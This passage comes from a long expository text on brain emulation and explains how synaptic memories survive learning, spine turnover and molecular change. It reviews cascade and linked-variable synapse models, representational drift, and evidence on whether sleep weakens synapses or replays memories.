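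This partly answers the question. The network came to represent its inputs somewhat differently, and the changes were not random. But the reply does not show that the network would stay stable if it had to learn much more. After the revision, the reviewer wrote that most of the weaknesses remained, although the paper now described them better.

A third reviewer objected that the weights were still changing after ten minutes. The authors answered that small changes never stop completely in a noisy network. They compared the later changes with a random walk, in which each weight takes steps of the same size in random directions. The weights moved much less than they would have in a random walk, so they seemed to be fluctuating around a stable arrangement. The authors accepted that the weights might shift again if the inputs changed or stopped. This limitation matters more for emulation than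 it did for the study, because an emulated person would meet new inputs all the time.

The model also left out long-term plasticity at inhibitory synapses, neuromodulators and the growth of new connections. Ten minutes is long enough to rule out the sudden failures that Zenke and colleagues saw within 20 seconds, but not the ones that appeared after 22 hours. The ten-minute simulation took about 2.4 million processor-core hours, so at that rate a full day would take nearly 350 million.

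## How memories outlast the synapses that hold them

An emulation whose activity stays healthy for years could still lose everything the original brain had learned. New learning changes the synapses that hold old memories, and living synapses also grow, shrink and disappear even when an animal doesn't seem to be learning. People still remember events from childhood, so something must protect memories from both kinds of change.

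### Why fast learning means fast forgetting

In the early 1990s a project led by Daniel Amit tried to build a memory network on an electronic chip. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, recounts that new memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the chip could store almost nothing. Models from the 1980s, such as the Hopfield network, had predicted a capacity proportional to the size of the network, but they let the weights grow without limit, which is impossible in a chip or a synapse.

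The simplest synapse with a limit is either weak or strong. Suppose each new memory requires every synapse to take one of the two states, chosen at random, and that a synapse obeys with probability q. A synapse that changes loses whatever it held before. After t more memories, the share of synapses that still carry the trace of the original one is therefore

q × (1 − q)^t.

The other memories add noise, and averaging over N independent synapses reduces that noise in proportion to √N. Leaving out constant factors, the strength of the trace relative to the noise is

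√N × q × (1 − q)^t,

and the memory is lost when this falls below about 1.

With one million synapses and q = 0.5, a new memory's trace starts at 500 times the noise but is lost in the noise after nine more memories are stored. Having a thousand times as many synapses would let the memory survive only five more. Lowering q, so that synapses change less often, makes memories last longer until q reaches about 0.0027. At that value a memory survives about 370 others, but its trace is only 2.7 times the noise even when new, so a partial or garbled reminder would probably not be enough to retrieve it.

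According to Fusi, giving each fast synapse m levels increases capacity by a factor of at most m², but capacity still grows only with the logarithm of N.

### How much synapses change without learning

Researchers can use microscopes to follow the same dendritic spines in a living animal for months. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2022) did this in four monkeys (*Stability and dynamics of dendritic spines in macaque prefrontal cortex*), and the review *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* gives comparable figures for young mice.

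| Spines | Interval | Lost | Newly formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque prefrontal cortex | 4 hours | About 1% | About 1% |
| Macaque prefrontal cortex | 7 days | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Macaque prefrontal cortex, spines formed in the previous week | 7 days | About 33% | – |
| Cortex of juvenile mice | 2 weeks | 13–20% | 5–8% |

These short-term rates overstate long-term loss. If macaque spines disappeared for good at 1 per cent every four hours, about a third would be gone in a week, but the monkeys lost only 6 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that spines often vanish and reappear at the same spot. A steady loss of 6 per cent per week would leave about 35 per cent after four months, but in the one monkey they followed for that long, 87 per cent of the original spines were still present. Most spines therefore seem to be stable, with a smaller group that turns over quickly.

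It is less clear how long spines last in the hippocampus. Rais and Wiegert (2026), in *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, point out that published results range from high stability to almost complete replacement within a few weeks. Many of the experiments used repeated anaesthesia, which affects spine survival. *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus*, which used a higher-resolution microscope over four days, supports the higher turnover figures. Someone building an emulation would not know which rate its hippocampus should match.

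Spines that survive also change size. *In Vivo Volume Dynamics of Dendritic Spines in the Neocortex* reports that spine volumes in the visual cortex of adult mice fluctuated about as much as in young hippocampal tissue, which the researchers had not expected. Small spines, however, fluctuated less than those in the hippocampal tissue, which may explain why relatively few of them disappear. In the macaques, about 1.5 per cent of the less mature spines became at least 15 per cent longer or shorter within a week.

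Synaptic molecules turn over even faster. Abraham and colleagues cite half-lives of two to five days for most synaptic proteins. With a half-life of three days, about a thousandth of the original molecules would remain after a month. A synapse can still keep its state if existing molecules pass it on to their replacements. One long-standing hypothesis is that active CaMKII molecules switch on each new one that arrives, while a mostly inactive group leaves new ones inactive.

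In 2017 Gianluigi Mongillo, Simon Rumpel and Yonatan Loewenstein argued that this spontaneous change seriously challenges the idea that synapses store memories. If changes unrelated to learning are as large as those that learning causes, they should gradually erase what the animal learned. Patrick Trettenbrein had gone further in his 2016 critique, *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory*. He cited experiments in which mice grew new spines as they learned a movement, and argued that ordinary turnover would eventually remove all of those spines.

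The macaque data weaken that extrapolation. New spines disappeared quickly at first, but the losses levelled off after three or four weeks, with 30 to 70 per cent surviving. Those spines did not come from training, so spines formed by learning may behave differently. Langille and Brown (2018), in *The Synaptic Theory of Memory*, reply to Trettenbrein that memories lie in whole networks of cells whose synapses have changed, so losing any single synapse matters less.

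It is also hard to say how much of the change is spontaneous, because a learning rule reacts to every spike, including random ones. Stubenrauch, Auer and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic synaptic dynamics under learning*, show mathematically that under a spike-timing rule, random spiking alone makes weights wander and degrades stored associations. In the model described in *Homeostatic Plasticity Achieved by Incorporation of Random Fluctuations and Soft-Bounded Hebbian Plasticity*, random spiking changed weights much more than the synapse's own molecular noise did, except when the neurons fell silent.

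Random spikes cause synapses in an emulation to wander as soon as the learning rule runs. The other source of wandering, molecular noise, is absent unless the builder adds it, and leaving it out could make some memories last too long.

### Tagging and capture

One way to protect important memories is to make most synaptic changes temporary and keep only a few. In the hippocampus, weak stimulation produces potentiation that fades within hours, while strong, repeated stimulation produces potentiation that lasts much longer and requires new proteins. A neuron makes many of these proteins in its cell body and must somehow direct them to the right synapses among thousands.

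In 1997 Uwe Frey and Richard Morris tested this with two separate sets of inputs to the same neurons. They first gave one set strong stimulation. Weak stimulation of the other set, which would normally have had only a brief effect, then produced lasting potentiation. This could happen even while a drug blocked the production of new proteins, so the second set must have used proteins that the neurons had made in response to stimulation of the first.

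The explanation is synaptic tagging and capture, which Fusi breaks down into four steps:

1. Activity strengthens the synapse and sets a temporary local tag.
2. Sufficiently strong activity, possibly at other synapses, makes the neuron produce and distribute plasticity-related proteins.
3. Tagged synapses capture these proteins.
4. The captured proteins stabilize the new strength.

In simplified form, let h be the tag, p the supply of proteins and z the lasting part of the weight. Then

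dz/dt = k × h × p,

where k sets the speed, and h is positive after potentiation and negative after depression. If either the tag or the protein is missing, the change fades. Suppose, as an invented example, that the tag has a time constant of 90 minutes. If proteins arrive after one hour, about 51 per cent of the tag remains to capture them. After four hours, only 7 per cent does.

What happens to a synapse therefore depends on events elsewhere in the neuron. An emulation that updated each weight only from the activity of the two neurons it connects would miss this effect, even with an accurate timing rule. To capture it, an emulation would need to track the tag at each synapse and the supply of proteins in each neuron, or perhaps in each branch, since dendrites make some proteins locally. Researchers have proposed CaMKII as part of the tag, but modellers generally use the tag and protein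 variables to represent groups of molecular changes.

### Synapses with several timescales

Tagging separates temporary changes from lasting ones, but lasting changes can still overwrite one another. In 2005 Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed the cascade model, in which a synapse becomes harder to change as experience repeatedly reinforces its current state.

The synapse is still either weak or strong, but each state has a series of hidden levels. A newly strengthened synapse starts at the top level, where the next weakening signal will almost certainly succeed. Another strengthening signal leaves its weight unchanged but may move it down a level. In a made-up example with five levels, the chance that a weakening signal succeeds might be 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 from top to bottom. A synapse at the bottom would resist about 15 such signals on average. Once weakened, it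 would move to the top level of the weak state and become easy to change again.

At any moment the network therefore contains both flexible and rigid synapses. A new memory strongly changes the flexible ones, and part of it survives in the rigid ones. The trace fades roughly as 1/t, much more slowly than the exponential decay of simple synapses. But Fusi acknowledges that capacity would scale the same way with N in a mixture of simple synapses with different fixed values of q. The hidden levels make the trace stronger.

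Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, improved the scaling by letting the slow parts of a synapse act back on the fast ones. They compare the synapse to a row of beakers connected by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synaptic weight. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid to that beaker, and weakening it removes some. The liquid then flows through the tubes until the levels even out. Later beakers are larger and have narrower tubes, so they fill and drain more slowly.

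Let uₖ be the level in beaker k, Cₖ its size and gₖ the width of the tube to the next beaker. For the beakers between the first and the last,

Cₖ × duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁ × (uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) − gₖ × (uₖ − uₖ₊₁).

Each beaker is twice the size of the previous one, and each tube is half as wide, so the timescale grows fourfold at every step. A single change to the weight then fades roughly as 1/√t. With any slower power law, the effects of past changes would accumulate and the weight would grow without limit.

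The table compares the models for one million synapses. The last two rows use the scaling laws √N and N/ln N without constant factors, so their values are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The rate of one new memory per minute is arbitrary, but Benna and Fusi also use it.

| Synapse | Strength of a new trace, relative to noise | Later memories it survives | Lifetime at one memory per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
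| Simple and fast (q = 0.5) | 500 | 9 | 9 minutes |
| Simple and slow (q = 0.0027) | 2.7 | 370 | 6 hours |
| Cascade | Up to about 1,000 | About 1,000 | 17 hours |
| Linked fast and slow variables | About 270 | About 72,000 | 50 days |

The advantage of linked variables grows with the number of synapses. For the 10¹⁴ synapses that Benna and Fusi assume for a human brain, linked variables would increase capacity by a factor of almost 10 million over earlier models of complex synapses. Each added variable multiplies the longest timescale by four, so about 13 variables per synapse would cover 80 years at one memory per minute.

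These figures are upper limits. They assume an ideal observer who can read every synapse, while a real neuron reads only its own inputs. They also assume that memories are random and unrelated, and that synapses change independently.

Simple synapses could also do better than the table shows if each memory involved only a few neurons. If 5 per cent of neurons are active and only synapses between active neurons change, each memory alters 0.25 per cent of the synapses, and forgetting may be about 400 times slower. But each memory holds less information, and very sparse activity makes it harder to apply what was learned to similar situations. Fusi therefore expects brains to combine sparse activity with complex synapses.

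Experimental support for the linked model is indirect. Real synapses do become harder to weaken after a long series of strengthening events. The model also reproduces the spacing effect, in which repetitions work best when they are neither too close together nor too far apart. When they are too close, a beaker reaches its limit and the extra liquid is lost, and when they are too far apart, the levels have almost evened out before the next repetition. Human forgetting often follows a power law too, but the exponent varies so much between experiments that this is poor evidence for any one model. Benna and Fusi suggest testing the model more directly by strengthening and weakening a synapse about 1,000 times in random order and measuring how long its past strength continues to predict its present strength.

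The model tolerates large errors in the sizes of the beakers and tubes, which helps a builder who has to guess them, and each slow variable needs only a few distinguishable levels. However, its performance drops sharply if strengthening and weakening are out of balance, and this balance is one of the least certain properties of the measured learning rules. For instance, one published fit to Bi and Poo's data implies that unrelated spikes strengthen a synapse overall, while another implies that they weaken it. A small bias in the learning rule could therefore make an emulation forget too much, even if its slow variables are well designed.

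### Growth and pruning of connections

So far we have treated the wiring as fixed, but neurons also create and remove synapses, which is called structural plasticity. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (Fauth, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews what drives it. Stimulation that causes long-term potentiation can produce new synapses within minutes, and stimulation that causes depression removes some. Over longer periods the effect can reverse. Silencing neurons for more than eight hours often makes them grow extra spines, and prolonged high activity reduces the number of spines. This reversal resembles homeostatic plasticity, but in some experiments long silence led to a loss of spines instead.

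Besides size, several other factors affect which synapses survive. Old spines last longer than new ones. New spines tend to cluster along a branch, perhaps because neighbours share stabilizing molecules. Supporting cells called glia help build and remove synapses. Even so, nobody can predict exactly where or when a synapse will appear or disappear. Turnover also continues when activity is blocked. Fauth and colleagues conclude that modellers must treat the process as partly random for now.

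A missing synapse and a synapse with zero weight have the same effect at any one moment, which is why many modellers have left structural plasticity out, but their effects may differ over time. A synapse with zero weight can recover immediately, while a missing one has to grow again, and it can do so only where an axon and a dendrite come close enough together. An emulation would therefore need the shapes of its neurons as well as their list of connections, even if its forward dynamics used point neurons.

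Fauth and colleagues describe three ways in which memories could survive synapse turnover. Some memories may depend on a core of long-lived synapses, like the stable majority in the macaques, but this cannot explain every case. Others may depend on pairs of neurons that share several synapses. As long as the connection remains effective, the two cells keep firing together, which helps new synapses replace lost ones. If a pair shared five synapses, for example, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of disappearing in a given week, the chance of losing all five that week would be 1 in 100,000. Much of the cortex may lack this protection, though. In Dorkenwald and colleagues' map, only about a sixth of the synapses belonged to pairs of cells that shared exactly two.

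Memories may also depend on groups of neurons, known as assemblies, in which the exact connections don't matter. If activity can spread through the group, stimulating some members reactivates the rest, which strengthens whatever connections the group has at the time. *Stable memory with unstable synapses* describes a related approach, in which a simulated network stored memories as oscillating patterns of activity. The network could retrieve them even though individual synapses fluctuated and homeostasis altered their strengths.

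Homeostatic growth can create assemblies without a Hebbian rule. In a 2018 model by Júlia Gallinaro and Stefan Rotter, neurons added connections when their activity was below a target and removed them when it was above. A group of neurons lost connections while it was being stimulated. When the stimulation ended, the activity of the whole group fell below the target, so its neurons all grew new connections at the same time, often to one another. The resulting assembly faded slowly. A builder who adds such a rule only to keep activity stable might also be adding a form of learning.

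Rais and Wiegert observed something like stable function despite changing synapses in living mice. Every four days for 16 days, they stimulated neurons in area CA3 of the hippocampus on one side of the brain and measured calcium responses in spines of CA1 neurons on the other side. Of the spines that responded, most did so in only one session, 12.0 per cent in two, 4.6 per cent in three and 1.1 per cent in four. Yet the share of responding spines on each dendrite and the dendrite's average response stayed about the same.

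Some of that variation may be measurement noise. These synapses often fail to release transmitter, so a working synapse could miss the threshold in one session and pass it in the next. The finding also shows only that total input stayed constant. A dendrite could receive the same amount of input from different neurons, which would be enough for stable activity but not necessarily for a stable memory.

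### Representational drift

Changes in synapses should eventually change what neurons respond to, and several groups have recorded such changes in response. In 2013 Yaniv Ziv and colleagues imaged place cells in mice that returned to the same track over several weeks. The set of cells that represented the track changed considerably between sessions, but enough cells kept responding to the same places for the researchers to work out where the mouse was. In 2017 Laura Driscoll and colleagues found a similar change in the parietal cortex while mice performed a familiar navigation task in virtual reality. In 2021 Carl Schoonover and colleagues reported that the olfactory cortex's responses to odours also changed over weeks, though more slowly for odours that the mice smelled every day.

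Representational drift is a gradual change in the set of neurons that respond to something, while behaviour stays the same. Some of the measured change may not come from synapses. An animal may run or pay attention slightly differently from week to week, and researchers may lose track of a cell under the microscope. Fauth and colleagues think structural plasticity probably contributes to drift, but they know of no model that explicitly includes both.

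Other brain areas must still make sense of the changing activity, and redundancy helps them do so. If a downstream neuron adds up the activity of two others, a drift in their contributions from 1 and 0 to 0.2 and 0.8 is harmless because the sum stays the same. But random drift would not preserve such sums forever, so errors would slowly accumulate.

In 2022 Michael Rule and Timothy O'Leary proposed that the downstream neurons keep relearning the code. Suppose a neuron recognizes a face from 100 inputs, and each week 5 per cent of them stop responding to the face while an equal number of other cells start. With frozen weights, the neuron would have only about 36 inputs that still responded to the face after 20 weeks. With Hebbian learning, the 95 inputs that remain after the first week still make the neuron fire. The five new cells fire at the same time, so their synapses strengthen. Homeostatic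 plasticity keeps the total input about constant, and the neuron can adjust in the same way the next week.

The neuron needs no outside teacher, because its own mostly correct response serves as the teaching signal. Rule and O'Leary add that connections among the downstream neurons can correct some of the remaining errors. According to Fauth and colleagues, a 2019 model by Daniel Acker and co-workers supports the general idea, because plasticity in the readout reduced the effects of random rewiring without any reward or error signal.

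The proposal works only if drift is slow and the brain uses the code often enough. If the face went unseen for 20 weeks, the hypothetical neuron could not follow the changes. Reactivation during sleep might fill such gaps. The theory shows that known forms of plasticity could keep codes aligned, but it does not show that brains do it this way.

If the proposal is right, freezing plasticity in only part of an emulation would be risky. A builder might freeze the cortex to protect old memories and personality but let the hippocampus keep learning. The hippocampal code would then drift, and the cortical neurons that read it could not adapt. Freezing both regions would at least keep them aligned.

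### What an emulation has to preserve

A living brain's synaptic weights change over a month, so an emulation is not necessarily faulty if its weights differ from the original's after that time. If synaptic change is partly random, even two perfect copies of the same brain would end up with different weights. Comparing an emulation with its original synapse by synapse therefore becomes less informative with time. The test of stability has to be whether the emulation still remembers what it knew and behaves as the original would.

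Synapse statistics can still reveal errors. If an emulated macaque lost 30 per cent of its prefrontal spines every week, its plasticity rules would be wrong even if it performed well that week. Behaviour alone could also miss slow damage to rarely used memories, which everyday activity does little to maintain.

The slow variables inside each synapse are the easiest part to leave out, because the emulation would run normally at first without them. A simplified version of Benna and Fusi's model represents a strong, long-established synapse as two beakers, both filled to a level of 1. The second beaker is twice as large as the first. One weakening event then removes one unit of liquid from the first beaker.

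| What the builder includes | Before the event | Just after | Once the levels settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both beakers, correctly filled | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Only the first beaker | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the complete synapse, the slow variable restores two-thirds of the old strength. Without it, a single event erases the memory at that synapse. If the slow variable were included but started at zero, the weight would fall from 1 to 0.33 before the emulation had learned anything.

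A scan does not directly show how full the hidden beakers are, so the simplest guess would be to set them all to the level of the measured weight. This would be about right for a synapse that had kept its strength for years. But if a synapse had changed an hour before preservation, it would make a passing fluctuation as durable as a long-held memory.

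## What sleep does and whether an emulation needs it

An emulation's builder could keep it awake indefinitely, but whether it would stay healthy depends on what sleep does to synapses. Neuroscientists' two leading proposals describe processes that could both happen in the same night. In renormalization, synapses strengthen overall during waking and weaken again during sleep. In systems consolidation, the hippocampus replays recent experience during sleep, and the cortex gradually learns from it.

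Human sleep cycles between two main kinds, non-REM and REM, about every 90 minutes. In deep non-REM sleep, cortical neurons repeatedly fall silent and resume firing together, which produces large slow waves in scalp recordings. In REM sleep, named after its rapid eye movements, cortical activity looks much more like it does during waking.

### The case for renormalization

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis in 2003. They argue that learning during waking mostly strengthens synapses, because a neuron that rarely fires can pass on a newly learned coincidence only if the synapses carrying it grow stronger. Stronger synapses use more energy and leave less capacity for further learning. Sleep is a good time to weaken them because the brain is cut off from the senses, so its spontaneous activity can sample all its memories, not just those relevant to its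 current surroundings.

Their group tested this with electron microscopy. *Ultrastructural Evidence for Synaptic Scaling Across the Wake/sleep Cycle* (de Vivo, Bellesi and colleagues, 2017) compared three groups of four mice. The first had mostly slept for about seven hours during the day, the second had stayed awake over the same hours because the researchers kept giving them new objects, and the third had been awake at night of their own accord. The team measured 6,920 synapses in the motor and sensory cortex without knowing which group each came from.

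The area of contact between axon and spine was 18.9 per cent smaller after sleep than after natural waking, and 17.5 per cent smaller than after enforced waking. The two waking groups hardly differed, so the time of day and the stress of being kept awake are unlikely explanations. Synapse density did not change.

After sleep, contact areas were about 12 per cent smaller among the smaller 80 per cent of synapses, while the largest 20 per cent showed no clear change. The overall decrease was bigger than the decrease in either group, possibly because a large synapse that shrinks past the boundary is then counted as a small one. No one saw individual synapses shrink, because each mouse provided tissue at only one moment.

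If sleep removes 18 per cent of the contact area, waking has to add 22 per cent to restore it (1/0.82 = 1.22). An emulation that copied only the waking half of this cycle, with no other restraint on growth, would have four times its original contact area after a week, though real synapses would reach their limits sooner. If human synapses behave in the same way, a brain preserved in the evening would also appear in the scan to have stronger synapses than the same brain preserved in the morning, and a frozen-weight emulation would keep those strengths permanently.

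In *Homer1a drives homeostatic scaling-down of excitatory synapses during sleep*, Diering, Nirujogi and colleagues (2017) followed the same synapses in living mice. They attached a fluorescent label to a component of AMPA receptors and imaged 383 spines in four animals at 10 p.m., when mice are usually awake, and at 10 a.m., when they usually sleep. In the sleep phase, 58 per cent of the spines had fewer labelled receptors and 42 per cent had more, and the average per spine fell.

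Here the spines with the most receptors lost the most, which seems to contradict de Vivo and colleagues' finding that the largest synapses were spared. Part of the pattern may be statistical, because a spine that measures high by chance will tend to measure lower the next time, even if nothing has changed. This effect can't explain why the average fell, though.

The same paper links the loss of AMPA receptors during sleep to Homer1a, a protein that neurons make when they are active. Noradrenaline, which is plentiful during waking, keeps Homer1a out of synapses. Adenosine, which builds up during waking and makes animals sleepy, helps it enter them. There, Homer1a alters signalling and the synapse loses AMPA receptors. Mice without the protein did not show this loss during the sleep phase.

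Keeping normal mice awake for the first four hours of their sleep phase drove even more Homer1a into their synapses, and their AMPA receptor levels were as low as in sleeping mice. Synapses can apparently begin to weaken in an animal that is awake but badly needs sleep. This is hard to reconcile with the electron microscopy, in which mice kept awake for about seven hours still had large synapses. If Diering and colleagues are right, an emulation would need the chemical signals that start the weakening, and disconnecting its senses for eight hours might not be enough.

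Diering and colleagues also tested memory by shocking mice in a particular cage at the start of their sleep phase, then giving some of them a drug that blocks the receptors through which Homer1a acts. A day later, the treated mice froze in fear more than untreated mice, both in that cage and in an unfamiliar one. The drug had no such effect when mice received it just before their waking phase. Weakening synapses during sleep may therefore help keep a memory specific. However, mice bred without Homer1a had normal fear memories, which the researchers attribute to compensation during development.

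### Evidence against a general weakening

Hengen, Torrado Pacheco and colleagues (2016) found that neurons in rats return to their set points while the animals are awake, which is evidence against sleep being the brain's main time for correcting itself. They blocked vision in one eye of young rats and recorded single neurons in the visual cortex continuously for more than 200 hours. Firing dropped at first, then climbed back over several days to each neuron's own earlier rate. According to Neuroscience News' *Sleep Suppresses Brain Rebalancing*, which the laboratory supplied, the recovery took place almost entirely while the rats were awake and active, and keeping them awake longer increased it.

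That experiment tested only recovery from too little activity. In *Sleep promotes downward firing rate homeostasis*, Torrado Pacheco, Bottorff and Turrigiano (2019) reopened the eye after the neurons had adjusted to its closure. Firing rates more than doubled by the second day, then fell, this time only during sleep, to within about 2 per cent of their earlier level by the fourth.

Neurons seem to need waking to correct their firing rates upward and sleep to correct them downward, at least in this part of the brain. Neurons on the other side of the brain, whose main input had not changed, did not fire more slowly during sleep. This is evidence against the idea that sleep weakens synapses every night regardless of what happened during the day.

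Cary and Turrigiano (2021), in *Stability of neocortical synapses across sleep and wake states*, looked directly for this nightly weakening. They used software to track in real time whether juvenile rats were asleep or awake, and took brain slices as soon as a rat had spent at least 65 per cent of the previous four hours in either state. Synaptic responses were the same after sleep and after waking, in both visual and prefrontal cortex. In living rats, signals from the thalamus, the main relay for sensory input to the cortex, also kept the same strength through long periods of sleep and waking.

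Age probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The rats were 25 to 31 days old, and the review *Structural synaptic plasticity across sleep and wake* gives the age of de Vivo and colleagues' mice as 30 days. But the mice spent longer asleep or awake than the rats did, and the two methods measure different things. The slice recordings measure the response to a single packet of transmitter. If a shrinking synapse lost some release sites but kept the same receptors at the others, its contact area would fall but its response to a single packet would not. Nobody has tested that explanation, and it would not account for the receptor loss that Diering and colleagues saw.

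Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can repeatedly count the excitatory synapses on a single neuron. In *Sleep pressure modulates single-neuron synapse number in zebrafish*, Suppermpool, Lyons and colleagues (2024) did this in the tectum, a visual area. The average count rose from 137 to 153 during the day and was 146 after the night, but the pattern differed by neuron type. One type gained about 15 synapses by day and lost about 18 by night, while another tended to do the opposite.

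The team then kept some larvae awake for the first four hours of the night by touching them gently with a paintbrush. The table gives the average change in synapses per hour.

| Part of the night | Undisturbed larvae | Larvae kept awake at first |
|---|---|---|
| First four hours | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| Remaining hours | +0.2 | −2.2 |

Synapse loss depended on how much the animal needed sleep. Undisturbed larvae lost synapses early in the night but not later, although they were still sleeping. Using drugs to make larvae sleep when they had little need for it caused no synapse loss unless the team also raised adenosine and blocked noradrenaline. The same two chemicals control Homer1a in mice, which makes the mechanism more convincing.

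The fish results also have limits. Synapse number changed in the larvae but not in the mice, and larvae are still growing. Their synaptic labels brightened by 36.8 per cent during the day and dimmed by 11.7 per cent at night, a net gain of about 21 per cent in one cycle, so the nightly loss reversed only part of the day's growth.

The experiments support a weaker claim than the original hypothesis. Sleep lets some synapses weaken, particularly after long waking or unusually high activity, but not equally in every cell or every night. Multiplying all of an emulation's weights by 0.82 each night would apply a rule that nobody has observed.

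### Sleep and the critical point

Sleep might restore something other than average synaptic strength. Suppose that each active neuron causes, on average, σ others to fire a moment later. This number is the branching ratio. If σ is below 1, a burst that starts with one neuron dies out after an average total of

1/(1 − σ)

spikes, which is 2 for σ = 0.5, 10 for σ = 0.9 and 50 for σ = 0.98. If σ is above 1, a burst can keep growing until something stops it. A network with σ = 1 is critical, and many theorists think brains work best close to that point, where signals can travel far without taking over. Keith Hengen, whose laboratory studies this at Washington University in St. Louis, told Medical Xpress (2024) that criticality "maximizes a bunch of features that sound very desirable for a brain".

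At a critical point, bursts of activity, called avalanches, should follow certain power laws. The number of avalanches of size S should fall as S^(−τ), the number lasting a time T should fall as T^(−α), and the average size of an avalanche should grow with its duration as T^β. Theory also requires that

β = (α − 1)/(τ − 1).

With τ = 1.5 and α = 2, for example, β should be 2. If the measured β is 1.8, the network's deviation from criticality is 0.2.

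Yifan Xu, Hengen and colleagues tracked this deviation in the cortex of eight rats for 10 to 14 days. It grew while the rats were awake and shrank while they slept. It was a better predictor of when they would next sleep than slow waves or their recent sleep. When the researchers kept the rats awake for an extra 90 minutes, the deviation grew although average firing rates stayed the same. Checking an emulation's average firing rate would therefore not reveal the deviation.

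*Inhibitory Decay and Supercritical Brain Dynamics During Sleep Deprivation* reports brain scans of 26 volunteers who stayed awake for 36 hours. The branching ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.08. At the first value, a burst of activity would shrink to 82 per cent of its starting size after ten steps; at the second, it would more than double. But the scans measure blood oxygen over seconds, so the ratio describes slow changes across large areas, not spikes passing between neurons. The rise correlated with how sleepy the volunteers felt but had little relation to their lapses of attention.

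Other evidence is mixed. *Criticality of neuronal avalanches in human sleep* found the expected power laws in sleeping people. But the review *Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant* describes recordings from patients in which the waking brain was below the critical point and came closer to it in deep sleep. It also describes a small study that could not confirm power laws under stricter criteria. Systems that are not critical can also produce power laws.

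If brains do operate near criticality, the renormalization figures are hard to reconcile with the σ measured in the volunteers. In the simplest network, σ is proportional to the excitatory weights, so a 22 per cent increase in those weights during the day would raise it from 0.98 to about 1.20. The volunteers reached only 1.08 after 36 hours. Either contact area overstates the change in a synapse's effect, or something else, such as stronger inhibition, offsets most of it. De Vivo and colleagues did not measure inhibitory synapses. If something does offset the daily growth, an emulation that included the growth but left out the offset could become unstable before its first sleep.

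### Replay and systems consolidation

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained why a brain might need two memory systems. Fast learning overwrites older knowledge. A network that changes slowly can build up general knowledge without losing it, but only if it keeps receiving old and new examples mixed together. They proposed that the hippocampus learns quickly and then repeatedly presents its memories to the slower-learning cortex.

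Non-REM sleep seems well suited to this. In the standard account, the steps are as follows:

1. During waking, the hippocampus stores an event by strengthening synapses between the neurons that were active.
2. During non-REM sleep, acetylcholine falls, which makes it easier for signals to pass from the hippocampus to the cortex.
3. A slow wave brings cortical neurons back from silence to firing, and the thalamus often adds a spindle, a burst of rhythmic activity that lasts about a second.
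4. The hippocampus produces a sharp-wave ripple, a very fast oscillation lasting roughly a tenth of a second, in which neurons often fire in the same order as during the event.
5. Cortical neurons that respond together change their connections slightly.

Replay runs much faster than the original event, up to about 20 times faster in rats. Two place cells that fired 200 milliseconds apart on a track might fire 10 milliseconds apart during a ripple. Under the spike-timing rule that Bi and Poo measured, the 10-millisecond gap would strengthen their connection about 80,000 times as much as the 200-millisecond gap. Single spike pairs may have little effect on the connection at natural calcium levels, but ripples contain the kind of rapid bursts that Inglebert and colleagues found more effective.

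In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues tested whether ripples matter for memory. Rats learned which arms of a maze always held food. While they rested and slept after each session, a computer detected ripples and interrupted them with a brief electrical pulse to the hippocampus. These rats learned less well than others that received as many pulses slightly later, outside the ripples. A year later, Valérie Ego-Stengel and Matthew Wilson had each rat learn two mazes and interrupted ripples after training on only one of them. The rats learned that maze more slowly.

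These experiments show that the hippocampus does something useful during ripples, but not that the cortex learns from it. Nicolas Maingret and colleagues came closer to showing this in 2016. They let rats explore two objects too briefly to remember them the next day. During the sleep that followed, they stimulated the cortex just after each ripple to produce a slow wave and a spindle. The next day the rats noticed that one object had moved, and neurons in their prefrontal cortex responded to the task differently. The same stimulation at other times did not help.

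Replay may also keep new and old memories apart. In 2025 Hongyu Chang and colleagues reported that the pupils of mice repeatedly narrow and widen during non-REM sleep. Recent experiences tended to replay while the pupils were narrow, and older memories were more likely to replay while they were wide. Interrupting ripples impaired memory only when the pupils were narrow.

Some researchers doubt that the cortex ever takes over completely from the hippocampus, because vivid memories of particular events may always need the hippocampus. Ripples also occur in quiet waking, so sleep may provide the best conditions for replay without being necessary. However, *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay* indicates that waking rest does not fully replace sleep.

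### Simulated sleep in models

In 2020, Oscar González and colleagues tested whether sleep could protect an old memory from a new one that uses the same neurons. Their model of the cortex and thalamus had spiking neurons and a spike-timing plasticity rule. They trained it to complete a sequence in which groups of neurons fired in one order, then trained it on the same groups in reverse. The second sequence damaged the first because connections in one direction strengthened while those in the opposite direction weakened.

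The team then put the model into slow-wave sleep by changing the settings that represent neuromodulators, and left the learning rule on. Both sequences replayed spontaneously during the slow waves, and afterwards the model could recall both. Some connections had come to serve one sequence and some the other, so the two competed for fewer synapses. This kind of replay needs some trace of the old memory to remain, so an emulation that stayed awake until new learning had fully overwritten a memory could not recover it by sleeping.

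A 2022 model by Dhairyya Singh, Kenneth Norman and Anna Schapiro has both a hippocampus and a cortex, with much simpler neurons. During simulated sleep, it receives no outside input. Activity settles into a stored pattern until short-term weakening of the active synapses pushes it into another. Meanwhile, inhibition rises and falls, repeatedly distorting the pattern, and the learning rule adjusts the weights to bring the distorted versions closer to the settled one.

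In the model's non-REM stage, the hippocampus and cortex are tightly linked, so new memories dominate. In its REM stage, the cortex runs more freely and mostly revisits old knowledge. The model learned a new environment with the least damage to its memory of a related older one when the two stages alternated. This is one possible reason why real sleep alternates between the stages, though the model was designed to give them those roles.

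Both models show that a network can protect its memories by running offline, without a stored copy of its earlier experiences. But the models held only a few memories, and their makers adjusted the sleep conditions by hand. Neither shows that sleep would protect a lifetime of memories in a full-sized brain.

### What an emulation would have to run

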